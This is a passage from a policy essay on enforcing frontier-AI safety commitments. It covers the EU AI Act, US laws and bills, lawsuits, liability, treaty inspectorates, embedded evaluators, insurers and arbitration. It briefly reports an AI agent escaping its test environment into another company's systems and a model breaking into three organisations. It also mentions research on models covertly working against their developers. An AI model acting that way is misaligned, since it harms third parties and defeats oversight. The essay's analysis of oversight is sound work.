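Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the rule reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay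 and protect the models from cyberattacks.

The Act contains no numerical limit like 10 attacks out of 50. Most large developers plan to show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Signatories commit to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and to hold back any model that exceeds it. A signatory that ignored its own limit would struggle to show that it had met its duty to reduce the risk, so the code gives some legal weight to promises like the one in the deployment case.

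### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can require documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the model and its source code.

Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may "request" that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could do this in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but has no means of switching the model off.

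The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers can be fined for breaching the Act's rules, refusing information or access, or ignoring a request for measures. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. If keeping the model on sale were worth $400 million in profit, as in the earlier example, the expected fine would exceed the profit only if the developer thought the chance of a maximum fine was above one in three. Fines also have to be proportionate, so a first one would probably be well below the maximum.

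The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers on schedule, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also gave the Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the power to carry out on-site inspections, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

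Under European Commission guidance, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The model in the deployment case would be new, so the rules would apply to it at once.

### The first cases under the Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests after incidents during the summer (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organisations. The Office made its requests formal because it thought the documents the two companies had volunteered were inadequate.

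Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the request for information as an investigation. But such a request is only an early step, and the reports do not show that the Commission has opened a formal proceeding that can end in a fine.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development. The text supports two readings. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent reached another company's computers. The developers could reply that they never intended this, and that a laboratory test does not stop being one because it failed.

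In the deployment case, the exclusion could matter a great deal in the two weeks before the developer released the model on 15 March, but would stop mattering on release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer with an unfavourable test result would have a reason to contest this power.

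### State laws in the United States

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws aimed at frontier developers. One is California's SB 53, the transparency act mentioned earlier, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

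New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.25% of a $400 million profit.

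In the deployment case, California's attorney general could argue that the developer had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework, but SB 53 does not give the attorney general power to block the release. The developer could also rewrite the framework first, because the law only requires it to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If it raised its limit from 10 attacks to 20 on 10 March, it could release the model on 15 March and explain the change as late as 9 April.

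The incident reports would not help much either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that has caused actual harm. A bad test result would not meet that definition, so reporting would begin only after the first attack.

These laws are weak partly by design. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state legislators then moved towards transparency and away from liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Publication lets residents and journalists compare what a developer promised with what it did, but somebody else has to act on any difference.

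Computing thresholds also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with fewer operations. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

### The federal bills

In early December 2026, the United States had voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord but no general federal law on frontier models. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

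| Proposal | What the government could block | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model judged too dangerous | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model whose release it had not approved | Depends on the regulator keeping up with releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and increases in capability that come too fast | Most measures would start after 18 months |

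The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. The July version based developers' duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, on their size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill.

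The main objection to its predecessor, a draft called the Great American AI Act, was that it would override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would have displaced so many of those laws. The later proposals avoid this.

In the deployment case, the MONITOR Act would help most, because the developer would need permission before 15 March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to decide to step in. The SAFE AI Act would probably come too late, because most of its measures would not start until July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. All three depend on Country A's government, and residents of Country B could not demand a refusal, even though they would benefit from one.

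The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal approval requirement would bind developers only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing agency. It adds that, with roughly five frontier companies to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

### Regulators and tribunals compared

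The table assumes that Country B is outside the EU, has included an arbitration clause in its licence and has given its regulator emergency powers. The European Commission row shows what would happen if the developer also released the model in the EU.

| | Who acts | How quickly | What they can order | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration under Country B's licence | Residents, or a body acting for them | About a week with an emergency arbitrator, plus time in Country A's courts | Withdrawal in Country B, and elsewhere if the licence allows | Limited grounds, in the courts of the seat |
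| Country B's regulator | Officials | Days, if they are ready | Withdrawal in Country B, and fines | Country B's courts |
| European Commission | AI Office staff | Unknown, but probably months | Withdrawal from the EU market, backed by fines | EU courts |
| California, under SB 53 | Attorney general | Months or longer | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | California's appeal courts |

The estimate of the Commission's timing is a guess from a single example. Hugging Face was breached in July, and the AI Office was still collecting information in mid-October. The developer also has procedural rights before any fine, including access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings, under Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

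Review by the EU's courts suits a dispute over safety better than the appeals in UNCITRAL's draft statute. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and a Commission decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it. An order to withdraw a model from the market could therefore still apply while the developer challenged it.

Residents have a smaller role here than in arbitration. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office has opened online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but the Office decides what to do with the information. Member states cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models either, because the Commission has exclusive power to do so. They can only ask it to act.

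Arbitration still has the advantage that the New York Convention helps enforce awards abroad, whereas Country A's courts would probably ignore an order from Country B's regulator. A licence could therefore use both, with the regulator stopping local sales at once while the residents sought the wider order through arbitration.

### Why a regulator may fail to act

Regulators can come to rely on the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, on 10 March, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU within two, while the United States waited until 13 March. A frontier developer would also know far more about its model than the officials judging it, which makes similar reliance likely. But the case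 is encouraging for Country B, because foreign regulators controlled access to their own airspace and did not have to wait for the manufacturer's home country to act.

Expert staff are scarce. Days before its powers began, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all the Office's AI safety staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel's 60 outside experts can warn the Office about risks, and the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. But these advisers can't replace staff who run tests every week.

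Foreign governments may also pressure a regulator. Stan recalls that President Trump threatened tariffs after the Commission fined Google. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, two years after opening its case. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission still enforces its digital laws, but a small country might give in to similar pressure. Arbitrators chosen for one case have no trade relationship to protect.

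Countries may make conflicting rules. A developer can usually satisfy several safety standards by meeting the strictest one everywhere, and often will if making separate versions would cost more. It can't do this when one government requires publication and another requires secrecy. For example, Country B might require the developer to publish how its model attacks water systems, while Country A treats the same information as a security secret.

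Strict rules may instead drive a developer out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-capable version of its Llama model in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. If a model is dangerous, withdrawal is partly what the regulator wants. But withdrawal doesn't protect Country B's water supply from an attacker in another country, and the regulator loses leverage over the company's next model.

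A fine also loses most of its force against a company with no assets or business at risk in the country. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, has no offices in the EU. French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview disputes that EU law applies to it and is not known to have paid. As with Ofcom's fine on 4chan, the regulators cannot count on American courts to collect the money.

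### Suing developers in national courts

Where a regulator will not act, private claimants and state officials can still go to court. On 12 November 2026, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

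California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice. Since 2004 private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. That would exclude most residents in the deployment case, but it may not exclude the nonprofits. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spent its own resources countering a practice that threatened its mission.

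Winning would be much harder than getting into court. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court said that judges may not use this law to forbid conduct the legislature has permitted. The developers will probably argue that California chose in SB 53 to make frontier development more transparent rather than ban it. The nonprofits can reply that regulating one aspect of an activity does not make the rest of it lawful. Even a sympathetic judge may hesitate to halt a whole line of research because of general warnings.

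A narrower suit would fit the deployment case better. The developer told the public that it would not release a model above the threshold, then released one. An attorney general could call that deceptive and ask a court to order the model's withdrawal, without proving a personal loss. Eight state attorneys general made a similar argument against OpenAI in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). But those suits concern harm that the states say users have already suffered.

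In a federal court, residents who had not yet suffered harm could seek an order to prevent it, but not damages. *TransUnion* barred damages for a mere risk of harm but recognised that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify such an order. A published score of 17 out of 50 might meet that test alongside evidence that somebody was planning an attack.

If residents of Country B sued in Country A, its courts might also send the case back to Country B. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A federal court in New York ruled in 1986 that Indian courts should hear the victims' claims. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million, though the Indian government had sought $3.3 billion. Residents could sue in Country B instead, but Country A's courts would be much less likely to enforce a foreign order to switch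 off a model than a foreign judgment for money.

Courts do not need the developer's consent, but they are slow, and a lawsuit started after an attack can only compensate the victims.

### Strict liability

A person harmed by an AI model normally has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the developer holds the records and there is no agreed standard of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that the model caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

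The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it fits the deployment case less well, because an attacker who asks the model to disable a water system intends the result, although the developer does not. Whether the Act covers the deployment case would depend largely on whose intentions count.

The EU has gone further for ordinary products. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new directive that treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A person who suffers injury or damage to private property need not prove fault, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The UNCITRAL rules contain no such presumption. Under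 the directive, the manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act contributed to the damage.

The directive would cover a model released in the EU in March 2027, but not the water company's business losses. No court has decided whether helping a criminal makes a model defective. Because the directive can be used only after harm occurs, it can prevent an attack only if the prospect of paying damages deters the developer from taking risks.

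That fear is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. In the earlier example, the model had a 3 percent chance of helping to cause $20 billion of damage, an expected cost of $600 million against a profit of $400 million. A developer that had to pay in full would hold the model back. If it would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its expected cost would fall to $300 million and releasing the model would be profitable. In this example, liability deters only a developer that could pay more than about $13.3 billion.

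The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed closing this gap with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. When a model caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add a sum reflecting the larger risk, so the developer would pay for that risk while it still had the money. But American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Under that limit, a near miss that caused $5 million of damage would bring at most about $45 million in punitive damages, far too little to change the developer's calculation. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the models.

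## Treaty inspectors, resident examiners and mutual insurance

Regulators, courts and tribunals need somebody to tell them when a developer has broken its promise. In the deployment case, an outside testing firm happened to do so two weeks before the release. Inspectors with a permanent right to inspect developers would make such reports depend less on luck, and some could also penalise the developer without a lawsuit.

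### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Each member declares its stockpiles and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

If one country suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can block the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused country may shield unrelated secrets, but it cannot refuse the inspection and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

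No country has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. Rival developers would have much the same reasons for not bringing claims against each other.

Inspectors establish the facts, but member governments decide how to respond. They can suspend a country's rights, recommend sanctions or take the matter to the United Nations. In March 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. At the time, the OPCW had no power to say who was responsible for an attack. Its members gave it that power in 2018 over Russian opposition, and its investigators blamed Syria in April 2020. The members took away Syria's vote in April 2021, four years after the attacks, and the penalty did Syria very little harm.

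Two members in a dispute can also take it to the International Court of Justice, but only if both agree, so this route has the same consent problem.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It sends inspectors and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If the inspectors find a problem, the agency's director general reports it to a Board of 35 governments. The Board decides whether the country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

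The Board's decisions depend partly on politics. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in breach. In 2005 it found Iran in breach over a far larger secret programme. The difference in scale may justify treating them differently, but South Korea also had more allies on the Board. Even in Iran's case, the UN did not impose sanctions until more than four years after the programme became public.

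The IAEA's standard agreement with each country contains an ad hoc arbitration clause. If the two sides disagree about what the agreement means, each appoints an arbitrator and those two choose a chair. If one side fails to appoint its arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice can do so. But the clause excludes disputes over a Board finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion of nuclear material to weapons, so a country under suspicion cannot delay the Board by demanding a tribunal. No country is publicly known to have used the clause.

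### The draft treaties on superintelligence

*An International Agreement*, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an inspectorate for AI. The institute is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At first inspectors would need continuous physical access, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

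*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of a 2025 book, sets out in Article XI how disputes would work. A country that suspects another of a breach notifies that country and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to rule and can also request a challenge inspection. If a majority of the council approves the inspection, the accused country has 24 hours to open the site, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait 108 hours.

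If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort it can recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The article sets no deadline for the council's ruling, and it gives neither side the right to go to a court or an arbitrator.

Much would depend on who sat on the council. The companion text gives it 15 members with one vote each, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. In *An International Agreement*, the United States and China are the only initial members. A council of two could hardly rule against either country unless that country voted against itself or the rules removed its vote.

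Neither draft covers the deployment case directly, because both mainly limit training and allow companies to keep running existing models. If the developer had used more than 10²⁴ operations, training the model would itself have been the breach, and inspectors should have caught it months before the release.

The threat of force could also make inspection harder. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. A country that expected air strikes after a bad finding would have good reason to keep inspectors away from its data centres.

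### Two less drastic proposals

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. It would allow large training runs, subject to audits of the model, the developer's security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. This comes closer to the deployment case, since a score of 17 out of 50 could trigger a pause. Some of these institutes already exist, but most have no legal power to stop a developer.

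In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies. A new International AI Organization would check whether each government properly oversaw its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. The model comes partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines.

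Under this scheme, Country B would not need any power over the developer, because Country A would have to control it or risk losing trade. But an audit of a government every few years would probably miss a single bad release. Withdrawing certification is also a crude penalty because it punishes every company in the country, and I doubt other governments would impose it on the United States over one model.

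### Objections to an AI inspectorate

Inspectors who can see enough to detect a breach can usually also see things that companies and armies want to keep secret. The companion text would require inspectors to report only what concerns the treaty. *An International Agreement* suggests more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Both approaches are sensible, but with less physical access, a government could hide a forbidden project at any site it called sensitive.

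The inspected country may also influence who inspects it, because under the companion text it must approve the inspectors. Iran showed the risk of this in September 2023, when it barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there.

Powerful countries may accept inspection in principle but refuse it when it matters. The United States championed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not allow members to refuse challenge inspections, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security. In 2017, Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions that would have extended an earlier investigation into Syrian chemical attacks.

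An AI treaty would need both the United States and China, and their talks have made little progress. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has announced any arrangement for inspecting the other's developers.

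No existing body could do the inspecting, either. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and it took effect in April 1997, which was fairly quick for a treaty. The IAEA was already more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of checking whether nuclear material was being diverted to weapons. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that the political will for its plan does not exist yet.

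### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside frontier developers by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would have access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls within one of them.

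METR staff had been working at Anthropic, unpaid, since August. In November, after eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it thought 1.3 or three times as fast was also plausible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to tell readers how much was missing, but they still have to trust its judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

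Anthropic has compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank cannot send its examiners home and they report to a regulator that can penalise it. METR's staff are at Anthropic at the company's invitation, no law requires it to keep them, and the only sanction they have is publicity.

A legal right to be on site does not guarantee tough inspection either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Months earlier, commission staff had drafted an order to close the plant for checks, but they let the owner delay. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely because of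 the cost to the owner.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the terms fell well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

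| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Main limits on publication | Redaction of confidential material, and limits on using what employees say | Redaction of non-public information, and nothing on models that only OpenAI's staff can use |

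Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe publicly the limits on its work as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a passage simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

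Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually transparent about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, vets its staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI redacts parts of the public version.

Under Transluce's terms, which ban publishing results about internal models, an evaluator in the deployment case who learned of the score on 1 March could have told the committee, but not the public until the developer released the model on 15 March. Country B's licence could fix this by requiring evaluators to tell the regulator as soon as a test result crosses the threshold.

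Critics worry mostly about the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Staff may also be wary of talking, because OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, one of whom had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach.

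OpenAI's agreements with assessors expire, so it would not need to expel one it disliked. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes to return has a reason to avoid a quarrel, much like an arbitrator who hopes for another appointment.

Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators. Goodfire may have had more at stake than a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

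Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. I know of no published terms that oblige a developer to hold back a model because an evaluator objects.

### A mutual insurer

An insurer can base its premiums on what an inspector finds. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, which its policyholders would own and whose losses they would share. It would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani et al. argue that courts are too slow for this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than expert investigations into what went wrong.

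An insurer could change the developer's decision in the earlier example, where releasing the new model carried an expected loss of $600 million against a profit of $400 million. Suppose five developers own the insurer equally. If each pays the same premium whatever it releases, the developer bears only $120 million, a fifth of the expected loss, and will release the model. Its four rivals bear the other $480 million and get none of the profit, so they would want the insurer to charge the developer the full $600 million. The developer would then hold the model back.

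But the owners care only about losses that the insurer must pay. If its policies covered at most $5 billion, a 3 percent chance of an attack would make the fair premium only $150 million, and the release would be profitable again. Developers would prefer a low limit, so the government would have to set it. It would also have to make insurance compulsory, since a developer with a risky model has the most reason to go uninsured.

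American nuclear operators have worked in roughly this way for decades. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants. Their mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The law also gives them a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident at any US plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor as of 2024.

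INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked here once a regulator had shown it was prepared to act.

The owners have reason to be strict, but they can also agree to be lenient. If all five developers planned to release similar models, each might accept a low price for the others' risks in return for a low price for its own. They could also overcharge a new competitor, or refuse to cover it, and justify this as caution. An insurer would be harder for the developers to capture if it had outside directors and a reinsurer that would lose its own money when prices were too low. Secrecy is another weakness,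 since INPO does not publish its grades.

### Licensed private certifiers

Governments could instead license private firms to certify developers, and require each developer to hold a certificate. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of this kind, in which the government sets the required outcome and competing private regulators work out how to achieve it. Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over harm.

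A certifier punishes a breach by withdrawing the certificate. If Country B let only certified models onto its market, losing the certificate would end legal sales there within days. But if the certificate only helped the developer in court, it might give up the certificate to release a profitable model.

Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, which would give them a reason to be lenient. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for more than a decade and announced its visits in advance. In March 2010 French government inspectors found that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it. EU law now requires certifiers of such products to make unannounced visits.

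An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that different payment rules would help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut their pollution.

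The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show which one mattered most. It is still much better evidence than most on this question, and it supports Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Country B could charge every licensed developer a levy, assign the testers itself and retest a sample of models.

### Disputes that arbitrators could decide

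Inspectors, insurers and certifiers would all make decisions that developers want to contest. Arbitration suits some of these disputes well because the two sides already have a contract and the question in dispute is narrow.

Transluce takes disagreements over redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the safety committee, all connected with OpenAI. A neutral technical arbitrator, named in the agreement, could instead read the disputed passage in private and decide within a week whether it was confidential. If not, the evaluator could publish it without asking a court to enforce the decision.

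Premiums and refusals of cover are another way to enforce safety obligations. In the mid-1980s, large American companies that could not buy enough liability insurance founded two insurers, ACE and XL, which they both owned and bought cover from. The insurers' standard policy, the Bermuda Form, sends disputes to ad hoc arbitration in London, usually before three arbitrators. This arrangement has lasted about 40 years, so sophisticated companies evidently find it workable. However, the cases are confidential, and an AI insurer should not copy that.

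A finding of breach needs more care. The IAEA keeps its most serious findings away from arbitrators, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with any order to stop a release. A tribunal could still decide afterwards whether the testers had followed the published procedure, as long as the order stayed in force until it ruled.

| Decision | Question for the arbitrator | What happens during the case |
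|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's redacted report | Does the passage fall within an agreed category? | The rest of the report appears on time |
| A higher premium | Did the insurer apply its own pricing rules? | The developer pays the higher premium, with a refund if it wins |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | Did the certifier follow the test procedure? | The model stays off the market |
| A treaty inspector's finding | Was the measurement accurate? | Any order to stop remains in force |

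An evaluator would bring the case over a redaction, but a developer or government that thought a decision was too harsh would bring the others. A captured inspector would make lenient decisions, which neither side would want to arbitrate. Country B could let the organisation that represents its residents challenge a pass, a low premium or an agreed redaction, much as WADA can bring challenges in doping cases.
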